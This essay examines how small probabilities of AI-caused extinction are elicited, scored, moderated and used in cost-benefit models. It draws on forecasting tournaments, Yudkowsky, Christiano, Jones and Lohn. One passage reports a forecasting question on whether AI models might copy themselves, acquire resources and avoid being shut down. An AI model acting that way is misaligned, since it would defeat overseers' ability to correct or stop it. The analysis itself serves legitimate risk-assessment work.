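When people give an estimate in percent, the number they report may be closer to 50% than their belief. In that case, someone who moderates the estimate to correct for overconfidence is adjusting a number that the percent format has already made less extreme.

Suppose a person gives AI extinction a 2% chance on one form and 1 in 30 million on the other, like the medians in the survey. Halving the log-odds with an anchor of 50% gives 12.5% and 0.018%, which still differ by a factor of almost 700. The linear rule, with 10% of the weight on an anchor of 10%, gives 2.8% and 1.0%. The linear result depends much less on the form, but only because a very small estimate has almost no effect on it.

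The survey does not show which form is closer to the truth. If the rare examples lowered the answers, 1 in 30 million is too low. People with an estimate below 1% can at least answer the question in both percent and odds. If someone's answers are 1% and 1 in 100,000, the gap shows how uncertain their log-odds are. The arithmetic mean of the two answers is 0.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 0.03%. As with two people who disagree, the arithmetic mean is right if one of the answers is correct and the person can't tell which.

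### What the scores register

A record of past forecasts would help to decide which answers to trust, if the scores picked up errors in small probabilities. The Brier score hardly does. If the right probability is q and a forecaster says p, the average cost of the error is

(p − q)².

Saying 99% when the right figure is 90% therefore adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score. Saying 0.01% when the right figure is 1% adds about 0.0001, no more than saying 51% when the right figure is 50%. The first increase is about 83 times the second, although the first error is only about half as large in log-odds.

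For the logarithmic score, the average cost is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Right probability | Stated probability | Average cost, Brier | Average cost, logarithmic (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01% | One in a million | 0.00000001 | 0.00036 |

Here the penalty for the first error is only four times the penalty for the second. The second and third rows show that the logarithmic score also penalizes understating a small risk by a factor of 100 nearly four times as heavily as overstating one by the same factor. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

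A forecaster can have a better Brier score than another despite much worse judgment about rare events. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 50 ordinary questions, where the correct probability is 50%, and 50 questions about rare events, where it is 1%. Ann is off by 5 percentage points on each ordinary question and exactly right on the rare events. Ben is off by 4 points on each ordinary question and says 0.01% for every rare event. Under the Brier score, Ben's errors add 0.085 to his total expected penalty and Ann's add 0.125 to hers, so Ben looks better. Under the logarithmic score, Ben's errors add 1.97 and Ann's add 0.25, so Ann looks better.

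These are averages over many possible outcomes. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 rare events happens, and in that case Ben can expect to beat Ann under the logarithmic score as well.

### How many forecasts a test needs

To detect Ben's error, someone has to ask him about enough rare events for at least one to happen. If the events are independent and each has probability r, the chance that none of n events happens is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

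| Stated probability | Right probability | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The test in the first row is quite informative. If 0.01% is right, there is only a 3% chance that any of the 299 events happens, so even one would count heavily against the forecaster. If none happens, the result favors 0.01% over 1% by about 20 to 1. A person who made two such forecasts every working day could finish this test in about seven months, but the test in the last row would take 60 years.

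Pessimists are easier to test. Someone who says 99% when the right figure is 90% has a 95% chance of at least one miss in 29 questions. A single miss would be weak evidence, because a forecaster who is right to say 99% still has a 25% chance of at least one, but a few dozen more questions would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The questions also have to be independent, and a large number of forecasts does not guarantee that. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made for the Good Judgment Project, but those forecasts covered only 288 questions. Even if every question had concerned an event with a stated probability of 0.01%, the project would have fallen just short of the 299 questions needed for the easiest test in the table.

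Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to coarser values and measured how much this reduced accuracy. Replacing numbers with phrases like "unlikely" lost information, and the loss did not depend on extreme estimates. This is good evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions in the middle of the scale. It does not show that they can distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance, because rounding one to the other changes the Brier score by at most about 0.0001 if the event does not happen.

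### The argument that nobody can measure this skill

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction by AI, because scores are insensitive to errors in very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who says 1% and another who says one in a million. Even if the first has the better record, that forecaster may be better at everyday questions but overestimate rare events ten-thousandfold.

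Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The right probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the right probability. G does too, except that G states 1% whenever the right probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

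Only one question in a hundred has a correct probability below 1%, and G's error on those questions is small. If ε is G's lower limit, the average difference between the two forecasters over all questions is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score. For a limit of 1%, these differences are 0.000025 and 0.0000003. The difference has to be distinguishable from chance variation in two sets of outcomes, so the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants. Including them raises the number of questions needed for each forecaster to about 2 billion with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score.

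However, the numbers are so large partly because of the test's design. If F and G answer the same questions, luck on questions above 1% affects both equally and cancels out. With either score, the comparison then needs only about a thousand questions whose correct probabilities are below 1%, or somewhat more. An organizer could run such a test by asking about rare events. If the forecaster's lower limit is 0.01% instead of 1%, the number rises to over a hundred thousand. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about estimates of one in a million, but they overstate the difficulty of telling a good forecaster from one who never goes below 1%.

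Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that does not depend on sample size. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections has no clear bearing on aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have a record on. A thousand questions about rare accidents would therefore show that someone handles small probabilities well, but not whether they understand AI.

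A small probability can be trustworthy even if the forecaster has no track record, provided it comes from a good model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur, and physics gives a rough idea of the size that would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory. To allow for the chance that a model is wrong, as the linear rule does, a forecaster needs both that chance and the risk if the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the forecaster has to guess both, since no model can supply them.

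Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so they say it is rational for an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of the range. Part of this effect is legitimate. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score, under both the logarithmic and the Brier score, by reporting their average, 0.505%. On the log-odds scale, that average is much closer to 1% than to 0.01%, but it is also the probability that gives the correct expected loss. Reporting 1% would score worse on average.

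Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why published estimates may be too high, such as the kind of people who choose to work on AI safety. They leave aside reasons for underestimation because the people calling for restrictions on AI development are the ones citing high estimates. A reader objected that the uncertainty applies to low estimates too, which seems right for moderation. If nobody can measure skill below 1%, an optimist at 0.01% has no more of a track record than a pessimist.

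### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare events with extreme consequences, made a related charge in 2022. He and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks through sports-like contests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this had never been the goal. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. The organizers avoided very likely and very unlikely events because forecasters can't show skill on questions that almost everybody gets right.

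In their reply, Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They add that neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping, because nobody had tested them on extreme risks.

They also argue that Taleb has to use small probabilities himself. He would limit precaution to risks that could spread through a whole system, and he accepts that some claims of danger are frivolous. Separating frivolous claims from serious ones requires judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes down a number. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could stop any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider.

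Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms with rough figures. A warning system that catches 50% of real threats raises a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases if superforecasters run it, and in 31% if ordinary forecasters do. If the system must catch 99% of real threats, those rates rise to 90% for superforecasters and 96% for ordinary forecasters. Better judgment helps much less when missing a threat is unacceptable, which supports Taleb's view that skill at ordinary forecasting is not enough for catastrophes. But these figures are extrapolated from ordinary questions, so they can't show how superforecasters would do on rare ones.

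Taleb and three co-authors continued the argument in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). Yes-or-no questions in forecasting contests ignore the size of a disaster. A question about whether a war will kill at least a million people treats one million deaths the same as 600 million. Tetlock and colleagues agree that extreme risks need different methods, in which forecasters give probabilities for a range of outcomes and receive logarithmic scores.

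Both sides of the exchange agree that a superforecaster's record is weak evidence about events below 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had said much the same before the tournament began. Their paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), describes forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

### Checks that do not require a catastrophe

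Karger suggests testing people on rare events whose frequencies are already known, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. A forecast of 0.01% for a single future event can only be checked against a yes or no outcome, so testing such forecasts takes hundreds of questions. With known frequencies, a researcher can see immediately from official statistics that an estimate was, for example, too low by a factor of 20. The researcher can then measure the error directly in log-odds and fit a slope, which would provide the calibration data that the two moderation rules lack below 1%.

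Another method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so they can be scored without waiting until 2100. In the tournament, the participants who were best at this gave lower probabilities of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters can now copy the tournament's published medians. The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If the percent format pulls all the answers toward 50%, the person who best predicts those answers will reproduce the distortion.

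Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and some at about 0.1%. The skeptics thought there was a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a move of 3.3 bits. If it did not, a person with exactly these numbers would have to lower the estimate only to 0.091% to be consistent. The outcome the skeptics expect would therefore barely change their estimate. The best of the project's questions could be expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the groups.

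## How the choice of scale changes expected-value conclusions

The expected loss from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. For an event that would kill all eight billion people, a probability of 0.01% means 800,000 expected deaths, and 1% means 80 million. An optimist who raises an estimate from 0.01% to 1% therefore multiplies the expected loss by 100, while a pessimist who lowers one from 99% to 90% reduces it by 9%, from 7.92 billion to 7.2 billion.

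Moving from 99% to 90% lowers the pessimist's expected deaths by 720 million, while moving from 0.01% to 1% raises the optimist's by 79 million. The pessimist's change is larger but less likely to alter a decision. If a safety measure removes a fixed share of the risk, almost any measure worth its cost at 99% is also worth it at 90%. For the optimist, the same measure could cost 50 times its expected benefit at 0.01% but only half its expected benefit at 1%.

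### Three models of what safety work does

Not all safety work removes a fixed share of the risk. A project with a small effect might remove 1/10,000 of the risk, raise the chance of survival by 1/10,000 of its current value, or add 0.0001 to the natural log-odds of survival. The table shows how many of eight billion lives the project would save on average in each case.

| What the project does | At 0.01% | At 1% | Factor | At 99% | At 90% | Factor |
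|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a share of the risk | 80 | 8,000 | 100 | 792,000 | 720,000 | 0.91 |
| Raises the chance of survival by a share | 799,920 | 792,000 | 0.99 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| Shifts the log-odds | 80 | 7,920 | 99 | 7,920 | 72,000 | 9.1 |

If p is the risk, the project's value is proportional to p in the top row, to 1 − p in the middle row and to p(1 − p) in the bottom row. A log-odds shift is worth most when the risk is 50% and very little when it is near 0% or 100%.

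Which row applies depends on how the catastrophe would come about. If a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, the risk is the product of their probabilities, so making one of them a tenth less likely removes a tenth of the risk. Four independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time give the optimist's 0.01%. If survival requires several things to go right, the chance of survival is the product of their probabilities, and making one of them a tenth more likely raises that chance by a tenth. Five independent requirements, each with a 40% chance of being met, leave about a 1% chance of survival, which is the pessimist's 99% risk.

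An optimist and a pessimist who reasoned in these ways should both value safety work more after moderating, the optimist by a factor of 100 and the pessimist by a factor of 10. The middle row hardly applies to optimists. A survival chance of 99.99% can't rise by much more than one part in 10,000, so the project in the table would remove almost all the danger.

The factor of 9.1 in the bottom row also needs care if the pessimist moderated with the linear rule. Suppose the argument for 99% has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 10%. The average is 90.1%, but in neither case is the risk actually near 90%. If the project shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, its value is proportional to

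0.9 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.0179,

which is only 1.8 times its value at 99%. Putting 90.1% straight into p(1 − p) would give a factor of 9. For the optimist at 0.01%, with the same chance of a flaw and the same anchor, the difference is small, a factor of 91 instead of 100.

A single p(doom) therefore doesn't determine what safety work is worth. One of Yudkowsky's objections to the number, quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, is that people need the probability of doom given some action. He would rather ask them for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. A reader replied that no policy makes extinction impossible, so people answering that question would still need a probability to decide how much safety is enough.

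### Layers of defense

In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes examines whether halving a risk is always worth the same. The question comes from a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in which a disaster has to start, then spread, then kill the last survivors. Prevention, response and resilience respectively lower the probabilities of these three stages. The risk of extinction is the product of the three probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total risk.

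Howes compares cutting extinction risk from 50% to 25% with cutting it from 1% to 0.5%. If survival has a fixed value, the first cut is worth 50 times as much as the second, because it lowers the risk by 25 percentage points instead of half a point. But if the risk recurs every year until extinction, the second cut is worth 50 times as much as the first. With a yearly risk of p, humanity can expect to survive for 1/p years, and permanently halving p adds another 1/p years. That gain is two years at 50% and 100 years at 1%.

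By this measure, an optimist who raises their estimate of a yearly risk from 0.01% to 1% should value permanently halving it less than before, since the gain falls from 10,000 years to 100. A higher risk makes reducing it more urgent, but it also means that the people saved this year will probably die in a later catastrophe.

The reversal occurs only if the total risk is cut permanently. Much AI safety work instead aims to reduce the risk during one dangerous period. If humanity would afterwards face a yearly risk of r from other causes, surviving the period gives it an expected 1/r more years, however risky the period was. The value of the work is then again proportional to the number of percentage points of risk it removes.

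Howes also considers log-odds as a measure of progress. When the total risk is small, its log-odds are approximately the sum of the logarithms of the layers' probabilities, so halving any layer's probability lowers the log-odds by about one bit. Howes wanted a scale on which every step down justifies the same spending, but found no good case that log-odds are that scale. He suspects it may be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate.

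### Counting progress in log-odds of survival

In a 2022 post arguing that humanity was almost certain to fail at making advanced AI safe, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by changes in the log-odds of survival, which he called "dignity". Doubling a chance of survival near 0% still leaves it near 0%, so the work can seem pointless. On the log-odds scale, doubling a tiny chance adds one bit, no matter how small the chance was. He later said that the post was about changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the target of raising the log-odds of survival for the sake of argument, but finds the idea of dying with dignity demotivating.

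Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disagreed with most of the post's claims about AI, liked the measure. In a comment, he gave a hypothetical example in which he put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%. A spectacular research success might lower Christiano's estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. That would halve Christiano's estimate and cut Yudkowsky's by only about 1%, but in log-odds the two changes are nearly equal, at 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits. Christiano thought people with very different views could more easily agree that some work gains one bit than that it halves the risk.

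Another commenter compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit is 3.3 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten. The two people can agree on the progress but disagree about its value. For someone with one guess, the digit raises the chance of opening a three-dial lock from 0.1% to 1%. With ten dials, the chance rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion, a gain ten million times smaller. In Christiano's example, the success saves 800 million expected lives by his estimate and 80 million by Yudkowsky's.

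Christiano gave a model in which research does add a fixed amount of log-odds. Suppose AI turns out safe if the quality of alignment research exceeds some unknown threshold t. If the possible quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and scale s, then

log-odds of success = (m − t)/s.

Research that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds whatever the threshold is, but this depends on the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, raising the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.23 bits to the log-odds if the chance of success is 50%, and 0.38 bits if it is 1%. The pessimist would then gain more bits from the same research, but far fewer percentage points.

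Maximizing average log-odds of survival can lead someone to choose the worse of two options. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that leads to either 0.1% or 1% with equal probability. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance of survival overall, but its average log-odds correspond to only 0.32%. Someone maximizing average log-odds would therefore choose the flat 0.5%, losing four million expected lives. They would also refuse free information about which of the two situations they were in, because it would lower their average log-odds. Above 50%, they would take too much risk, choosing an even gamble between 99% and 99.9% over a certain 99.6%, although the gamble averages 99.45%.

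Yudkowsky replied that one should maximize the probability of survival in the long run and use log-odds only as a short-term guide, while the chance is low and more opportunities lie ahead. He compared this to a gambler who bets a fraction of their money each time instead of all of it at once. His advice fits the arithmetic if gains accumulate. At a 1% chance of survival, one bit adds about 1 percentage point. If other people's work adds six bits, the chance rises to 39%, and one more bit raises it to 56%, a gain of 17 points.

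But as the commenter pointed out, someone who expects those six bits should not be at 1%, since their present estimate should already include the help they expect. The measure makes more sense for someone who is unsure whether the help will come. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano recommends it for a similar reason. People who think humanity is doomed may be tempted to assume one particular lucky break and plan for it, but they will probably guess the wrong one. Maximizing the log-odds of success is a more general way to prepare for luck.

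### Moderating the tournament's medians

The next table moderates the median estimates of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Rule | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.38% | 3% |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 10% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 1% | 0.62% | 1.7% |
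| Linear, w = 18.4%, anchor 50% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Linear, w = 10%, anchor 1% | 0.44% | 2.8% |

The highest of the superforecasters' moderated figures is more than 20 times the lowest, while the two groups' original figures differed by a factor of 8. How someone moderates can therefore affect the expected loss more than which group they trust. The log-odds rule with an anchor of 50% multiplies the superforecasters' expected loss by 15, and the linear rule with an anchor of 10% multiplies it by 3.5. With an anchor of 1%, both rules lower the experts' figure.

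### A spending threshold

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates how large a risk must be to justify spending. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. He gives no weight to future generations.

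In his baseline case, the danger arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and nothing if it is below about 0.24%. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.01% would therefore spend nothing but, after moderating that estimate to 1% by either rule, would spend almost a sixth of GDP a year.

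These percentages seem far too high, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a person's remaining life after those ten years at roughly 120 years of consumption, so a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth only 0.4 years of consumption. His results follow if the model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If it includes all ten years of lost consumption, the threshold rises tenfold, to about 2.4%.

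| Estimate | Risk | Share of GDP, Jones's model | Share of GDP, all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist, moderated | 1% | 16% | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 5% | 0 |
| Superforecasters, linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% | 1.3% | 19% | 0 |
| Superforecasters, log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | 5.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Experts | 3% | 27% | 3% |
| Experts, linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% | 3.7% | 30% | 5% |
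| Experts, log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | 15.0% | 43% | 20% |

In the last column, the superforecasters' median justifies spending either a tenth of GDP or nothing, depending on which rule is used. The table overstates the case for spending for both groups, because their forecasts run to 2100 and the model assumes that the whole risk arrives within about a decade.

Jones's simpler calculation does not have the same problem. Paying $100,000 per person over 20 years to remove a 1% risk would take about 5% of GDP a year, or less if the money removed only part of the risk. He told Gilson (2026) that a 1% risk is enough to justify large spending, so nobody has to believe in a 90% risk to want to act. But in about a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

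Another economic model raises an optimist's probability of catastrophe without arguing for the change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) concludes that even with LeCun's low estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk. The paper represents his view with probabilities of 1%, but he gave a figure below 0.01% in 2024. The amount worth paying to remove a small risk is roughly proportional to the risk, so his own figure would justify about a hundredth as much.

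Spending to reduce even a very small risk can be justified if it is effective. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on Jones's work, estimates the chance that an asteroid will devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that American efforts since 2015 have halved it. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,100 expected lives for roughly $3 billion, or about $0.7 million per life. At the $7.5 million per life that Chevalier takes from Jones, it would be worth about $31 billion.

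By this reckoning, an optimist who puts the risk to Americans from AI at 0.01% should pay up to $128 billion to halve it, if anyone knew how. At 1%, the limit would be almost $13 trillion. Chevalier concludes more pessimistically from the asteroid program that governments spend far less on extinction risks than the usual value of a life would imply. One possible reason is that the public finds low probabilities hard to judge.

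Moderating a probability can also change the conclusion about whether to build advanced AI at all. Jones (2025) asks in a set of slides what one-time risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in exchange for 10% annual economic growth. If people value extra consumption highly even when they are rich, the limit is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, the limit is 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates. A pessimist who moves from 99% to 90% stays above all these limits, and an optimist who moves from 0.01% to 1% stays below most of them. The superforecasters' 0.38% would exceed the 2% limit if moderated to 5.8%, but not if moderated to 1.3%.

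### When the stakes are huge

Some arguments multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, such as the lives of all future generations. Suppose one claim has a probability of one in a million and concerns the eight billion people alive today, while another has a probability of one in a trillion and concerns eight trillion future people.

| Rule | Expected deaths, one-in-a-million claim | Expected deaths, one-in-a-trillion claim |
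|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 8,000 | 8 |
| Linear, w = 10%, anchor 10% | 80 million | 80 billion |
| Log-odds, g = 0.5, anchor 50% | 8 million | 8 million |

Before moderation, the claim about today's population has 1,000 times the expected loss of the claim with the larger stakes. The linear rule raises both probabilities to its floor of 1%, so the claim with the larger stakes now has 1,000 times the expected loss of the other. Since the floor is the same for every claim, anyone can raise the expected loss that a follower of this rule calculates just by inventing a larger disaster.

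The log-odds rule sets no minimum probability, but with a slope of 1/2 it raises one in a trillion to one in a million, which is enough to make the two claims equally important. At that slope, a claim with stakes 100 times as large has the same moderated expected loss only if its original probability is 10,000 times lower. People often guard against extravagant claims by assuming that the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. Even if it does, the log-odds rule makes the expected loss grow with the stakes, though more slowly than the probability-scale rule does.

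The linear rule can use a different anchor for each claim. Even if the reason for dismissing a bizarre threat turns out to be wrong, the threat may still be one of trillions that a person could have made up, in which case its anchor should be tiny. An anchor of 10% is reasonable only for a danger that would still look serious without the argument against it.

### How small a probability anyone can defend

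Alexander argued that AI is a danger of this serious kind. A charity's AI risk calculator offered no probability below 0.01%, and readers complained that they wanted to enter one in a million or less. The journalist Dylan Matthews had suggested that the chance of a person affecting AI risk might be 10^−67. Alexander replied that this is far lower than the chance, in any given second, of being hit by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist's bomb at once while also winning the lottery twice in a row.

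Matthews's figure of 10^−67 was for one person's influence on the risk rather than the risk itself. Such figures can reasonably be very small, but 10^−67 is too small. If the risk is 0.01% and all eight billion people together could halve it, each person's equal share of that reduction is about 6 × 10^−15, which is more than 10^52 times as large as Matthews's figure.

Alexander argued against odds of one in a million by citing experiments in which people who gave those odds were wrong about one time in twenty. He also calculated that a million statements, at 25 to a page, would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligent AI this century at one in a million should expect to make only one mistake in 27 such volumes of similar predictions about technology. Experts have done much worse. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly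 for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

In his most useful argument, he looks for specific ways a very low estimate could be wrong. Unlike a general warning about overconfidence, this shows what someone would have to believe to hold the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineers can create thousands of people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that those people would then invent human-level AI. This route alone gives human-level AI a probability of one in 10,000. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million has to believe that this route and every other, including routes they have never considered, is less likely than that.

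Alexander accepts tiny probabilities when a good model supports them, as in his lottery example, but counting possibilities is easy to misuse. About 150 million Americans could legally become president, yet giving Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance before the 2016 election would have been absurd, because polls showed she was far more likely to win than almost anyone else. For AI, Alexander pointed to surveys of researchers, which implied a risk of a few percent.

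Moderation handles a probability of 10^−67 badly on either scale, and the results provide little information about AI. Halving the log-odds gives 3 × 10^−34, which is still negligible, so someone can protect any conclusion from the log-odds rule by starting with an absurd enough number. The linear rule with an anchor of 10% gives 1%, the minimum it allows.

The 1% figures in Alexander's example may also partly reflect the habit of thinking in percent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum with a background in finance complained that people treat 1% as the natural number for something very unlikely. If they were used to basis points, they might say one basis point (0.01%) instead. Multiplying two such probabilities would give one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000.

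The commenter asked about the chance that humanity will survive for a billion years, which affects how much would be lost in an extinction. Many people find it hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity won't survive that long. The commenter started from civilization's age of about 10,000 years and gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000, then a 50% chance of lasting the next 20,000, doubling the period each time. This gives a roughly 0.001% chance of reaching a billion years. A 1% chance of a billion years contributes ten million expected years, while a 0.001% chance contributes only 10,000.

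Refusing to use extreme probabilities for each millennium leads to an extreme probability over a billion years. A billion years is a million millennia, so if nobody may be more than 99.99% sure that humanity will survive any one of them, the chance of surviving them all is at most 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 × 10^−44. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving a billion years must therefore be extremely confident that it will survive most of the millennia. The commenter acknowledged that this could be reasonable, since a civilization that has already lasted 500 million years has probably found a way to be safe.

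Others defended round percentages from experience. One forecaster estimated that when fairly good forecasters feel completely certain about a new question, they are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time. That error rate is a reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but not a calculation like the one above, which multiplies many moderate probabilities.

### Deciding without a single probability

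In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) thinks the problem begins with asking for a single probability. He imagines that someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two represents ignorance about the unseen sides. Someone who judges by the three visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

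Lohn describes an expert's view of AI with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). He calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The result is 25% for an expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, and also for one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996, even though the first thinks the evidence is complete and points to a one in four chance while the second knows almost nothing.

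Lohn applies this to the project in which skeptics gave about 0.1% and worried participants about 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the skeptics had strong evidence against it and the worried group had almost none. They would then disagree about the case for safety rather than the case for danger. This is only a possibility, because nobody had asked the participants for these numbers. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

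Lohn's adjustment for an unreliable expert is the linear rule with the anchor left open. It multiplies C and N by the expert's reliability and assigns the rest to ignorance. If an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, an estimate of 0.01% becomes a Belief of 0.009% and a Plausibility of 10.009%, which are exactly what the linear rule gives with anchors of 0% and 100%. For eight billion people, the expected loss is then between 720,000 and 801 million deaths. For an estimate of 99%, the range of 89.1% to 99.1% found earlier means 7.1 to 7.9 billion deaths. The expected loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 1,000 for the optimist, but only by a factor of about 1.1 for the pessimist.

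A decision still requires some way of choosing within the range. A ticket that pays $60 if the die shows a star is worth $10 by Belief and $40 by Plausibility, so the range does not determine whether to buy it for $25. A government that acted on Belief would ignore any danger it had no evidence about, while one that acted on Plausibility would have to treat every unrefuted story as certain, which is worse than the linear rule's floor. Lohn's formula for the probability, C/(C + N), does not help either, because reducing C and N by the same proportion leaves the result unchanged, so an unreliable expert's estimate of 0.01% would stay at 0.01%.

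Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the remainder represents certainty of safety, one standard method gives 4.2% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that an important shortcoming is that the methods give different and sometimes paradoxical results. He also says that Belief and Plausibility may prove less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, and that the main purpose of the two measures is to describe and communicate risk better.
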